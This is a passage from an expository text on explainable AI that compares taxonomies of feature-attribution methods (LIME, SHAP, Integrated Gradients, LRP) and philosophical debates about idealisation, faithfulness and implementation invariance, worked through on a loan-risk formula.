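Mittelstadt's later chapter, *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, changes some of this vocabulary. "Transparency" now refers to how the people and institutions around a system designed, tested and govern it. "Interpretability" covers the system itself, both its *functionality* (the calculations inside the model) and its *behaviour* (the model's outputs). An explanation of behaviour identifies important influences on a particular output and does not need the full set of relationships inside the model. The chapter separates the distinction between functionality and behaviour from the choice between designing an understandable model and analysing a finished one. This fixes the problem with "post-hoc" in the 2019 paper, because an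 explanation produced after training can now concern either functionality or behaviour.

The chapter also separates an *approximation model* from an *explanatory statement*, a sentence about the causes of something, and Mittelstadt regards the first as a tool for deriving the second. With LIME on the loan formula, the approximation is the fitted model, −4.33 + 11 × (debt on) + 12 × (term on). Someone might derive from it the statement "your extra debt added 11 points to your risk". The coefficient is correct in the sense that no other value fits the weighted samples better, but the statement is false because the extra debt adds either 3 or 15 points, depending on the term. People can therefore introduce errors when they put the coefficient into words, even if the software works as intended.

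The chapter's definition of approximation models blurs its distinction between functionality and behaviour. It describes these models as approximating the *functionality* of a black box, but LIME has access only to the black box's outputs. By the chapter's own definitions, LIME therefore imitates behaviour.

Mittelstadt then classifies explanations by completeness. A *full* explanation would give the entire causal history of an output, and a *partial* one gives less. The chapter counts most methods as partial, whether they select some of the causes or replace the model with a simpler one, but these two approaches seem importantly different. Ruben, whom the chapter quotes, defines a partial explanation as a full explanation with some part left out. The bank's −88 points for income meets that definition, because it can be a step in the bank's own calculation. LIME's 11 does not, because a full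 account of the lender's formula would not contain it. LIME's figure may still be a useful simplification, but calling it partial suggests that it is part of the full explanation.

### Where surveys place particular methods

The chapter relies for its catalogue of methods on *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018), which sorts methods by the problem they solve. *Model explanation* imitates the whole black box with an understandable model. *Outcome explanation* gives the reasons for one output. *Inspection* produces a picture or text that helps people understand how the black box works or why it favours certain predictions. *Transparent box design* trains an understandable model from the start instead of explaining a black box.

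The survey defines these problems formally. An outcome explanation method takes a black box b and a dataset D and returns an understandable local predictor c that can mimic b. A second function then produces the explanation e for an input x:

f(b, D) = c, and ε(b, c, x) = e

An inspection method skips the predictor and returns a representation v directly:

f(b, D) = v

LIME fully fits the definition of outcome explanation, with its fitted linear model as c and the coefficients as e. Guidotti and colleagues also put saliency masks in this class, including Grad-CAM, which makes heatmaps from the activity and gradients in a late layer of an image network. But Grad-CAM has no local predictor that one could run on another image. They put Integrated Gradients in the inspection class, as a kind of *sensitivity analysis*, which studies how uncertainty in a model's inputs relates to uncertainty in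 its output. People can use heatmaps from Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients to answer much the same question about an image, yet the survey places the two methods in different classes. It also describes one gradient method in the inspection class as "an inspection for outcome explanation".

Mittelstadt keeps LIME and saliency masks under outcome explanation and sensitivity analysis under model inspection. The chapter cites Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper as an example of "influential instances", a class for methods that identify important training cases, although SHAP does not identify them.

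Other surveys have kept the division. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) says that outcome explanation is meant to give the reasons for a specific outcome and inspection is meant to show how the black box works, though it reorganises its own catalogue by type of data. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025) still lists saliency masks and sensitivity analysis as separate techniques. Taken literally, the division gives Integrated Gradients a more ambitious aim than LIME, since only inspection is meant to show how the model works. The arithmetic doesn't support this, because Integrated Gradients gives identical scores to two networks that compute the same function, even if they compute it differently.

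The chapter's other catalogue comes from Christoph Molnar, who wrote a handbook on interpretable machine learning, and sorts methods by what they return. A list of scores is a *feature summary statistic*, and a heatmap is a *feature summary visualization*. The other classes are *model internals* (such as learned weights or the structure of a tree), *data points* and *intrinsically interpretable models*. LIME belongs in two classes, because its fitted model is interpretable and its coefficients summarise features. Integrated Gradients returns one number per feature, so it is a feature summary statistic. These classes describe only the form of the result. The gradient's 20 for debt and the Shapley value's 9 are both feature summaries, but a reader cannot tell from that label what either number measures.

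### Questions about what, why, how and where

Philosophers have proposed schemes that classify explanations more directly by what they explain. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adapts the levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr used for the brain. Explaining *what* a system does means describing how it maps inputs to outputs. Explaining *why* it does this, in Zednik's sense, means identifying the pattern in the world that the mapping tracks. Explaining *how* means describing the series of intermediate states between input and output, and explaining *where* means identifying the hardware that carries them out.

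Zednik says that heatmaps answer "what" questions and sometimes "why" questions. If the highlighted pixels in a picture of a handwritten 2 look like a 2, the network is probably responding to the digit. In a probably apocryphal story, a network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks by the weather in the photographs, and a heatmap would have highlighted the clouds. Heatmaps help only if people can recognise what is highlighted, and networks often respond to patterns that nobody has a name for. Zednik suggests that LIME may help in such cases, at the risk of oversimplifying.

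Answering "how" requires examining a network's internal states. Zednik describes work by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema on networks that evaluate expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). One strategy is to work out each bracket when it closes. Another is to keep a running total from left to right, flipping signs as needed. Both give −1, but after reading the 3, a network using the first strategy should have stored −1, and a network using the second should have stored 6. The researchers trained additional networks to read the stored values and found that these values matched the running total better. Changing a number in the expression affects the answer equally under either strategy, so scores based on such effects could not have shown which one the network used.

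Zednik's main example of a heatmap method is layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes responsibility for the output backwards through the network's units to the input pixels. Although the method uses the network's internal activity at every layer, he classes its result as an answer to "what", because the heatmap concerns only the input and doesn't describe the internal activity used to calculate it.

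He does not regard this as a defect. In his loan example, applicants and regulators mostly need answers to "why", and normally only the people who build and repair the system need answers to "how". If he is right, the four loan scores could serve an applicant well without describing the internal process. But they would have to be right about the pattern the model tracks, and an applicant cannot check that by eye because a loan model's scores do not form a picture.

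### Interpretation as a relation between explanations

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks already have explanations, because a network's output can be deduced from its structure, its weights and an input. This explanation is hopelessly complicated, but they hold that complexity only makes it harder to understand and that it is still an explanation. They say people lack *interpretation*, the process of turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

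This typology classifies interpretations by comparing the new explanation with the old one. An interpretation is *total* if it changes every part of the explanation, including the thing explained, and *partial* if it keeps some part, typically the thing explained. It is *local* if it covers only some of the old explanation's cases, and *global* otherwise. It is *isomorphic* if it has the same content in a more familiar form, and *approximative* if it is only similar to the old explanation.

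This scheme separates two ideas that "local approximation" runs together. For one-year loans, the lender's formula reduces to risk = debt². That is local and simpler, and exactly right. Erasmus and colleagues class LIME, SHAP and input heatmaps as both local and approximative. They define a good approximation of a network f as a function g with a small squared difference between the two outputs:

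∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx

That standard concerns only outputs, so the adding program and the table of stored answers from the first section would count as perfect approximations of each other.

SHAP does not fit their description very well. They say that LIME and SHAP find a neighbourhood by measuring distance from the input and then fit a model there. LIME does that, but KernelSHAP gives samples near the reference as much weight as samples near the applicant. With four features, a sample that keeps one of the applicant's values gets a weight of 0.25, the same as a sample that keeps three, and one that keeps two gets 0.125. SHAP is still local because it explains one output.

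### Explanations as diagnostics

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, sorts explanations along two axes, from mechanistic to social and from particular to general. This gives four types:

| | Particular | General |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Diagnostic: mechanisms in the model behind one output | Expectation: regularities in how the model behaves |
| Social | Explication: making an output understandable to someone | Role: whether the model suits its place in society |

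Yao classifies saliency maps, LIME and Shapley values as "diagnostic" explanations, which are meant to describe the model's internal process, unlike the classes where feature attribution is usually placed. He calls them diagnostic because they identify input features that affect the output. On the theory of causation he adopts, X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y, so those features count as causes. But he also adopts an account of mechanisms as parts and activities organised to produce something, and a loan applicant's income is not part of the lender's model. The scores can therefore identify causes of an output without describing the mechanism that connects those causes to it.

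*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets stricter criteria for explanations in mechanistic interpretability, which is research that identifies parts inside a trained network and the role each plays in its computation. An explanation must be falsifiable, concern the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, and describe a causal mechanism. A list of feature scores might meet some of these criteria, but it would not describe a causal mechanism. SHAP with the conditional rule is closer to another type of explanation the paper lists, such as explaining ice cream sales by their correlation with temperature.

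Yao is wary of giving attributions too much authority. He compares them to an aircraft's flight recorder, which records the state of the plane before a crash, though the causes may also lie in the maintenance, the pilots' training or the rules. He recommends calling such methods "AI Model Diagnostics" instead of explanations. But he also says that explanations for the public should rest on accurate diagnostics, so his scheme still needs a description of the mechanism, which feature scores alone cannot provide.

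| Scheme | Class of feature attribution | Does the class claim to describe the internal process? |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Post-hoc | Usually not |
| Mittelstadt and colleagues | Post-hoc, mostly local approximation | No, only how the model behaved and why |
| Mittelstadt | Partial explanation of behaviour | No |
| Guidotti and colleagues | LIME and saliency masks: outcome explanation; Integrated Gradients: inspection | Outcome explanation: no; inspection: sometimes |
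| Molnar | Feature summary | No, "model internals" is a separate class |
| Zednik | Answers to "what" and "why" | No, that would answer "how" |
| Erasmus and colleagues | Local and approximative | No, the outputs have to be similar |
| Yao | Diagnostic | Yes |

### Whether Integrated Gradients is an approximation

Several of these schemes treat attribution as approximation, and Mittelstadt and colleagues' comparison with scientific models depends on that view. LIME is an approximation by construction, and the gradient is one in a limiting sense. SHAP can be described as an approximation or not, because KernelSHAP's regression gives the same Shapley values as averaging over the orders in which features are added, which involves no fitted model. Integrated Gradients only divides up an output, which in the loan example means 9.67 points for debt and 9.33 for term.

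One could still build a linear model from those scores:

risk ≈ 1 + 9.67 × (debt on) + 9.33 × (term on)

Treated as an approximation model, Integrated Gradients gives exactly the right risk for the applicant and for the reference person. If only the debt is changed from the reference person's value to the applicant's, it predicts 10.67, but the true risk is 4. If only the term is changed, it predicts 10.33, but the true risk is 5. Integrated Gradients is not designed to predict these mixed cases. Any other scores that satisfy completeness would also be right for the applicant and the reference person. If being right for those two people is enough to make a method an approximation model, then calling it one adds no information beyond the fact that it satisfies completeness.

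It seems better not to use the label for Integrated Gradients. The 2019 paper partly allows for this, since it says that local explanations either fit a simpler model or measure how the prediction changes when variables change. But its warning about approximations then needs rewording. The 9.67 is an exact answer to a question about one path between two points, so there is no range within which it predicts well and outside which it fails. The danger is that a reader takes it as the answer to a different question, such as how much the risk would fall without the extra debt (15 points).

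The same danger affects SHAP. Mittelstadt and colleagues say that in some cases, including LIME and SHAP, the weights can be read directly as sensitivities, meaning how much the output changes when a feature changes. That reading fails for the loan formula, because SHAP gives debt 9 points but changing the debt would lower the applicant's risk by 15.

"Explanatory statement" is a closer fit if the statement includes the reference and the method, as in "of the 19 points between you and the reference person, Integrated Gradients assigns 9.67 to your debt". Even this statement is not purely about causes, because the split of the 12 joint points depends on the path the method uses. Similarly, an accountant can divide a shared cost between two departments correctly by the accounting rules without describing anything that either department did.

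### What a class can settle

A classification can settle what a method is supposed to explain, and therefore what would count as evidence against it. If a lender offers LIME's scores as an outcome explanation, someone can check whether the local model agrees with the black box near the applicant. That check is not enough if the lender offers the scores as an account of the mechanism, because someone then has to examine the black box's calculations. There is also no reason to fault a method for failing to explain something it was not supposed to explain. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) reviews the types of explanation in the philosophy of science and concludes that each has its advantages and that different types suit different goals.

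Classifying a method does not show that it succeeds. A program that printed random numbers next to an applicant's features would still produce a feature summary in Molnar's sense. Guidotti and colleagues' definition is stricter, because it requires a local predictor that can mimic the black box, but they assign methods to classes according to how they are designed, without testing each one. Mittelstadt distinguishes whether an explanation is causally valid from whether it conveys something relevant to its audience. An explanation can have either property without the other, and its class does not guarantee either one.

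Guidotti and colleagues propose measuring an approximation's *fidelity*, which is like accuracy but compares the simple model's outputs with the black box's instead of the true answers. On the four cases of the loan formula, LIME's fitted model is off by 1.33 points for the applicant, 2.67 for each mixed case and 5.33 for the reference person. Whether those errors are acceptable depends on how the lender wants to use the fitted model.

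## Whether a simplified picture of a model can still explain it

Mittelstadt and colleagues compared approximations with scientific models mainly to warn that a refused applicant cannot tell where an approximation fails. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), by the philosopher Andrés Páez, presents the same comparison as encouraging, because scientific models help people understand things. Some critics think both views are too generous and hold that a picture that gets a model's workings wrong does not explain the model at all.

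### The rationalisation objection

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, collect the critics' statements before answering them. Babic and colleagues call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" that gives people only "ersatz" understanding. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Put as an argument, the objection runs:

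1. An attribution method works differently from the model it explains. LIME, for example, fits a sum to a lender's formula that multiplies.
2. Its results match the model imperfectly. On the loan formula (risk = debt² × term), LIME's fitted model puts the applicant's risk at 18.67 instead of 20.
3. An explanation has to describe what produced the output, so anything that works differently and matches imperfectly gives little or no understanding of it.

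The attribution is then at best a rationalisation, an account that makes the output look sensible without showing how it came about. Hatherley and colleagues give an example of the harm this can do. A manager rejects a proposal and blames the budget, but is really worried about what the change would do to their own job, so anyone who finds the money will still be turned down.

Attribution methods clearly work differently from most models. The claim that they match the model imperfectly fits LIME well, but exact Shapley values and Integrated Gradients do not predict outputs, so they make no predictions that could be wrong. Rudin's argument also proves less than it seems to, because a simpler explanation can be exactly right if it covers only some cases, as the lender's formula for one-year loans showed. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether a method that works differently from the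 model and matches it imperfectly gives little understanding of it.

### Fleisher's reply and the ideal gas law

The philosopher Will Fleisher rejects that step. Scientists often learn from *idealised* models, which are deliberately inaccurate, and Fleisher thinks LIME produces models of this kind.

The standard example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas in moles, T its temperature and R a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up no space and never attracted each other, which is false of every gas. Physicists also have a more accurate equation, which adds corrections for the interactions between molecules:

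PV / nRT = 1 + B × (n/V) + C × (n/V)² + …

B and C depend on the gas and the temperature. For carbon dioxide near room temperature, B is about −0.12 litres per mole. When one mole fills 25 litres, at roughly atmospheric pressure, the B term lowers the pressure by only 0.5%. When the same amount of gas fills half a litre, that term alone lowers the pressure by 24%.

The equation therefore shows where the false assumption is harmless. The assumption is also informative, because setting the interactions to zero shows that they make almost no difference at low pressure. This would be hard to see among the many terms of a fully accurate equation.

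Fleisher claims three similar benefits for LIME. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, summarises them as simplifying, flagging what made a difference, and focusing on one causal pattern. When LIME greys out everything in a photograph except a cat's face, it falsely represents the background as having no influence, but it correctly shows the viewer that the background hardly mattered. *Idealization and Explainable AI*, a conference abstract, adds that whether an idealisation is suitable depends on the particular black box and the audience.

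Fleisher is replying to the claim that post-hoc explanations cannot work in principle, and accepts that methods disagree, that people can manipulate them, and that successful uses may be rare at present. The comparison with gases is also imperfect, because someone using LIME on a neural network has no series of corrections from which to calculate the error. Fleisher answers that scientists often lack one too, and judge their models by how well they predict. But a lender can test an approximation more easily than most scientists, such as those who study the climate and cannot rerun it with one factor changed. The lender can run its model on as many invented applicants as it likes, so an approximation that hasn't been checked is usually one that nobody tried to check.

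### Sullivan's test for a successful idealisation

Some idealisations fail. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM used a nitrogen pollution model that counted deposits from roads only within 5 kilometres, to save computation, but followed deposits from farms much further. This overstated the farms' share of the pollution, and the institute later removed the shortcut. The ideal gas law also contains falsehoods, and Sullivan proposes checking five things to determine what separates the two cases.

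The people who build an explanation have to say what it is for, because which distortions matter depends on the purpose. The 5-kilometre limit mattered because it distorted the comparison between farms and roads that people wanted from the model. The original LIME paper says its explanations are meant to support user trust, a purpose Sullivan finds ambiguous. Patients often trust a doctor without understanding the diagnosis, while in other settings people trust a decision only once they understand the reasoning.

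There should be an **idealisation practice**, meaning a recognised way of simplifying, with an argument for why it works. Sullivan tries out the philosopher Michael Strevens's account of *minimalist idealisation*, which allows a modeller to distort only what makes no difference to the outcome.

**Ideals.** These are the values behind the practice. For minimalist idealisation they are simplicity and isolating the factors that made the difference.

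**Rules.** A rule turns the ideals into something one can test. With b for the black box and e for the explanation model, Sullivan considers three:

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Map | b(x) = e(x) for every input x |
| Elimination | Removing any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the black box's decision unchanged |
| Prob | One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold |

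The loan formula shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose again that the lender accepts any risk up to 10. On all four combinations that LIME sampled, its fitted model gives the right decision but the wrong risk, so it passes the map rule if one compares decisions and fails if one compares risks.

The elimination rule depends on what counts as removing a feature, which is the same problem as choosing the reference input. If the reference person also wants a five-year loan, SHAP gives the term a score of zero. That score passes the rule when the applicant's term is replaced with the reference person's, because nothing changes, but fails when the term is replaced with one year, because the risk falls to 4 and the lender accepts.

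**User-facing explanation.** The people who receive the explanation must understand its purpose and limits. The ideal gas law meets this requirement well, largely because its users know enough physics to see which parts of it are idealised.

### Why LIME and SHAP fail it, and what might help

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP fail as minimalist idealisations, mainly because they don't meet the rules for such idealisations. In a comparison by Lakkaraju and colleagues, the best method agreed with the black box nearly 85% of the time, and LIME often scored lower. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that hid their most important feature from both LIME and SHAP. The methods may also fail on purpose and presentation, because developers can choose whichever explanation users will find agreeable.

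The verdict on the rules seems partly too harsh. The map rule requires agreement on every input, but LIME is only meant to be accurate near one. Elimination is fairer because one can check it for each decision, though Sullivan knew of no experiment that had done so. The test from the first section that keeps only the highly scored words comes close, but it removes all the other words at once instead of trying every subset. Rigged classifiers show that the methods can break the rule, but not how often this happens with models that nobody designed to deceive.

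Minimalist idealisation is also stricter than what Fleisher has in mind. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats share blood. Population size and sexual reproduction affect evolution, but the biologists leave them out because they would obscure the pattern of interest. If LIME may do the same, then breaking the elimination rule no longer rules it out as an explanation. But a biologist chooses which factors to leave out and tells the reader, whereas LIME's sampling and fitting determine what is left out for each applicant, who doesn't find out what it was.

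One remedy Sullivan proposes is to use several imperfect models together, as chemists do with two incompatible theories of bonding. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations would each show one aspect of a decision. Combining them might also make manipulation harder, since attacks designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. But someone would have to work out how to combine conflicting results, and several explanations at once can overwhelm people, so the remedy may suit engineers better than applicants.

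*How can we trust opaque systems?* similarly calls for agreement between methods, but first requires each method to give consistent results by itself. The reasoning comes from the biologist Richard Levins, who described truth as "the intersection of independent lies". LIME and SHAP are too closely related to count as independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between methods that go wrong in different ways.

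Sullivan suggests that feature attribution may instead be a new kind of idealisation. Scientists usually ignore local details to find a general pattern, whereas LIME distorts the general pattern to describe one case. Naming this practice would not justify it, so researchers would have to show why it is legitimate.

### Better than random

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) sets a much lower standard. It excludes methods that do no better than random attribution and defends those with "imperfect but non-trivial fidelity". Their explanations can be true within limits that the explainer states, which Oh calls *bounded factivity*. Oh also points out that human experts often explain their judgements after the fact, and inaccurately, yet people rely on them.

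The condition may exclude some of the methods that most need defending, since Oh cites work finding that many popular methods perform no better than random attribution (a later section covers the theorem behind it). A method could also beat chance and still be wrong about many applicants. The comparison with experts has a weakness too. People rely on an expert's judgement because of its track record. A model's track record similarly supports relying on its outputs, but not believing the explanation, which has a separate track record or none.

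A later version of *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) puts more weight on methods designed and validated for a particular task. Its case study is by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to detect type 2 diabetes from images of pancreas tissue. Attributions helped direct the researchers' attention to fat cells. The researchers then measured the tissue and found that islets, the clusters of cells that produce hormones such as insulin, were closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes. The study was a success, but its measurements would have been just as good if the attributions had misdescribed the network. It supports using attributions as a source of hypotheses about the body. This version of the paper also acknowledges that it does not provide a way to measure "bounds".

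Oh has since narrowed the claim. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly reliable model with a perfectly faithful explanation cannot show how the world works. Reliability compares the model's predictions with what happens, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither comparison shows whether the model reaches its results the way nature does. Attributions can suggest how something might work, but independent evidence is needed to establish that it does work that way.

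David Watson, who writes on the philosophy of machine learning, traces some of the field's disputes to the same gap, which is that researchers ask for faithful explanations without saying whether they should be faithful to the model or to the world. For example, a lower heart rate might change a program's diagnosis of a rare disease even though heart rate only accompanies the real cause. A refused applicant who asks about the decision needs an explanation of the model, so Oh and Jin's argument leaves open whether attributions can provide one.

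Other recent replies defend the explanations for their usefulness rather than their accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they had highlighted X-rays than when they had the black box alone. But Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system, which highlights punctuation when its answer is wrong, would also make its users more accurate, so the experiment cannot show that the highlights described the model.

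*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) borrows Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory has to fit the observations and be useful but need not be literally true. By this standard, an explanation has to fit the model's outputs but need not describe the internal process that produced them, and it makes no claim about that process. *Put it to the Test* (2025) similarly holds that attributions can bring real scientific understanding, provided that researchers make them testable.

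### A known range and a user who knows it

Watson also complains that popular methods rarely provide error rates or define how far a "local" explanation applies, and that they give people a finished explanation when people need to ask questions. Both complaints are relevant to what Fleisher's defence requires. The ideal gas law explains because physicists know the pressures at which it holds, and a lender can similarly work out where an approximation of its formula holds.

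For a five-year loan, the true risk is 5 × debt², and the gradient's approximation from the last section becomes 20 × debt − 20. They differ by 5 × (debt − 2)², so the approximation is within one point of the true risk for debts between about $15,600 and $24,400. In that range, "each further $1,000 of debt adds about two points" is a good simplification.

Suppose the applicant receives the approximation without the range. It predicts that paying off $5,000 would lower the risk to exactly 10, which is enough for approval. But the true risk would be 11.25, and the lender would refuse again. If the applicant also had the range, they would see that a debt of $15,000 lies outside it and that they should ask before paying.

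Nobody could derive the range this way for a neural network, but the lender could estimate it by running the network on many invented applicants and counting how often the approximation missed by more than a point. If the applicant then asked about paying off $6,000, the lender would do best to use its own formula rather than the approximation. With the debt at $14,000, the formula gives 9.8 and an approval.

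## Whether the scores show how the model computes its output

A lender may know exactly how well an approximation predicts its model's outputs without knowing whether the model computes them in a similar way. Many attribution methods provably produce the same scores for programs with the same outputs, such as the adding program and the table of stored answers from the first section.

### Two programs with the same scores

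Suppose two programs each receive two numbers, a and b. Program A adds them and squares the result. Program B squares each number, doubles their product, and adds up the three terms. Algebra guarantees that the outputs agree for every a and b, since (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b². With a = 3, b = 2 and a reference input of zero for both, they give:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | (a + b)² | a² + 2ab + b² |
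| Intermediate results | 5 | 9, 12 and 4 |
| Output | 25 | 25 |
| Gradient (a, b) | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Integrated Gradients (a, b) | 15, 10 | 15, 10 |
| Shapley value (a, b) | 15, 10 | 15, 10 |

Both slopes equal 2(a + b), which averages 5 along the straight line from the reference, so Integrated Gradients gives 3 × 5 = 15 to a and 2 × 5 = 10 to b. The Shapley value depends only on the outputs with a alone (9), b alone (4) and both (25). Adding a raises the output by 9 if it comes first and by 21 if it comes second, for an average of 15.

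These scores are consistent with either program. The 15 is 3 × 5, which fits a program that computes the sum 5 along the way. It is also 9 plus half of 12, which fits a program that computes a² and 2ab.

A method has *implementation invariance* if two models that give the same output for every input always get the same scores. In symbols, if F(z) = G(z) for all z, then φᵢ(x; F) = φᵢ(x; G) for every feature i and input x. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan made this a requirement in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), and Integrated Gradients meets it because it uses only the gradients of the function the network represents. Any method that uses only a model's outputs, such as LIME or KernelSHAP, also has the property, because the two models return the same output for every input.

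The designers of Integrated Gradients wanted the method to have implementation invariance. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), an earlier paper on the method, states that attributions should ideally depend on what a network computes and not on how someone built it. *Explaining Explanations* (2020), which extends Integrated Gradients to pairs of features, warns that scores without this property may encode "unimportant aspects of model structure". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives architecture as an example of what the scores should ignore, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* (October 2026) still adopts the requirement. But a person who asks about the model's internal process is asking about those aspects of structure, which implementation invariance keeps out of the scores.

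The argument shows that the scores come from information that does not include the internal process, whichever program is running. It does not require a lender to own both programs, so it holds even if exact twins are rare because two trained networks hardly ever agree on every input.

The scores can still rule out some processes. If the output of a lender's model changes when only the debt changes, any program that produces the same outputs must use the debt at some point. A nonzero score for debt from SHAP with the independent rule therefore shows that debt enters the calculation, but not at which step or in combination with which other inputs.

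### Methods that use a network's internal values

Some methods do use the model's internals. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Zednik's example of a heatmap method, works back from the output, dividing each unit's "relevance" among the units that fed into it. Sarpong and Commey explain that the total must stay the same from layer to layer, so the input scores add up to the output. How much relevance each input receives depends on the rule for dividing it.

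*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) shows that LRP lacks implementation invariance, using a product of three numbers. A program can compute it as (x₁x₂)x₃ or as x₁(x₂x₃). If the product is 24 and each multiplication splits its relevance equally, LRP gives:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero gives 8 to each number in both cases. The LRP scores therefore contain information about the process. Someone who knows the splitting rule can infer from scores of 6, 6 and 12 that x₃ entered last, but someone who doesn't will probably conclude, wrongly, that x₃ mattered twice as much as the others. The paper suggests that the attention calculations in transformers, the networks behind today's language models, may cause the same problem.

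LRP can give two different processes the same scores even though it uses internal values. Its basic rule for a sum divides relevance in proportion to what each term adds. In Program A, LRP passes all 25 points from the square to the sum and divides them 3 to 2, so a gets 15 and b gets 10. In Program B, the 9 points from a² go to a, the 4 from b² go to b, and the 12 from 2ab are split equally between a and b, so the scores are again 15 and 10.

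*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) shows that LRP's dependence on a model's internals can mislead badly. The experiment used an image classifier in which some regions of the image had no connection to the output being explained. The researchers then inserted an extra layer with two neurons that received signals from those regions but cancelled each other out in the next layer, so every output stayed the same. A common version of LRP, which follows only positive contributions, traced relevance back through one of the two neurons, left out the other, and assigned nearly all the scores to regions that could not affect the output. The scores were wrong about which regions influenced the output, and they also misrepresented how the model computed it by omitting the cancellation.

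LRP's lack of implementation invariance is a defect if the reader wants to know what influenced the output. Scores can reveal the internal process only if they depend on it and the reader knows how. Even then, LRP's result lists only inputs, so it leaves out Program A's intermediate 5. A later section covers methods that score the units inside a network.

### What a list of inputs leaves out

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that this gap is a limitation in principle, not a fault of any one method. They want to know a trained system's *functional organisation*, meaning which parts formed during training, what each does, and how they work together. They write that LIME and counterfactual explanations do not show how the internal structure turns inputs into outputs, and that people cannot piece this together by running several such methods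 independently.

CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. A heatmap that highlighted the label would be correct, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond to both images and written words. That finding let them explain the mistake and expect similar ones with other labels.

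The heatmap is more useful here than Kästner and Crook allow. A curious engineer who saw the label highlighted would try other labels and soon discover the pattern. But the engineer would first need to come across a labelled apple, and Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed the problem.

They also describe what a successful account of functional organisation looks like. Chris Olah and colleagues studied how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves, which involves about 50,000 of its parameters across five layers. They found that early units detect simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves. One of the researchers then used this description to set the parameters of a new curve detector by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. A heatmap does not describe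 any of a detector's parts, so nobody could rebuild the detector from one.

Knowing which inputs had an influence may be enough for many people. Kästner and Crook concede much of this. They credit LIME with helping people judge which of two classifiers is better, accept that some methods suffice to explain particular outputs, and say that studying a system's organisation may be worth the effort only when the stakes are high. In Zednik's loan example, too, applicants mostly needed to know what pattern the model tracked. People who oversee a system need to know more, because they have to anticipate cases that have not yet occurred. Kästner and Crook cite Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, under which the people overseeing a high-risk system should understand its capacities and limitations and watch for unexpected behaviour.

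The reply also depends on researchers being able to tell whether the scores measure influence correctly. The usual tests alter the input and observe how the output changes, but they are less conclusive than they seem if the model processes altered inputs differently from ordinary ones.

### When an altered input takes another route

Suppose a lender's software uses a cruder backup formula for any application with a blank field. Testing attribution scores by blanking out fields will then show how the backup formula behaves, even though the main formula produced the applicant's refusal.

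Neural networks can do something similar without being programmed to. Zhang and McMillan (2025) call this *pathway rerouting* in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. They distinguish *output faithfulness*, how much changing the highly scored features changes the output, from *internal faithfulness*, how much those features act through the computation that produced the original output.

Researchers usually measure output faithfulness for images with two tests. The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in order of their scores, highest first. The insertion score is the average probability that the model assigns to its original answer along the way:

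insertion score = (1/|Q|) × Σ p(image with its lowest-scored fraction q blanked out)

where the sum runs over a set Q of fractions. The deletion test blanks out the highest-scored pixels first, so a lower average is better.

Zhang and McMillan tested what happens when a method simply maximises the insertion score. Their program searches for the pixels to keep when 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% or 10% of the image is removed, making 100 small adjustments at each level to raise the model's confidence in its original answer. Each set of kept pixels must contain the previous, smaller set. The attribution map is the average of the five masks.

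They then measured whether a high insertion score depended on the original computation. For each image, they took a late layer of the network, with 512 channels in a network called VGG16 and 2,048 in one called ResNet50. A channel is a group of units that detect the same pattern at different places in the image. They switched off one channel at a time, always the one whose loss most reduced the model's confidence in its answer to the intact image, until that confidence had fallen by half. With those channels still off, they repeated the insertion test and computed

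ρ = insertion score with the channels off / insertion score with the channels on

If ρ is 0.4, the map keeps 40% of its score without the channels that supported the original answer. If ρ is near 1, the score hardly depends on those channels, so the model must reach the answer from the partly restored images in some other way.

The table gives some of the results for 3,000 photographs, including results for the heatmap method Grad-CAM and for RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the model's output.

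| Method | Insertion, VGG16 | ρ, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | ρ, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
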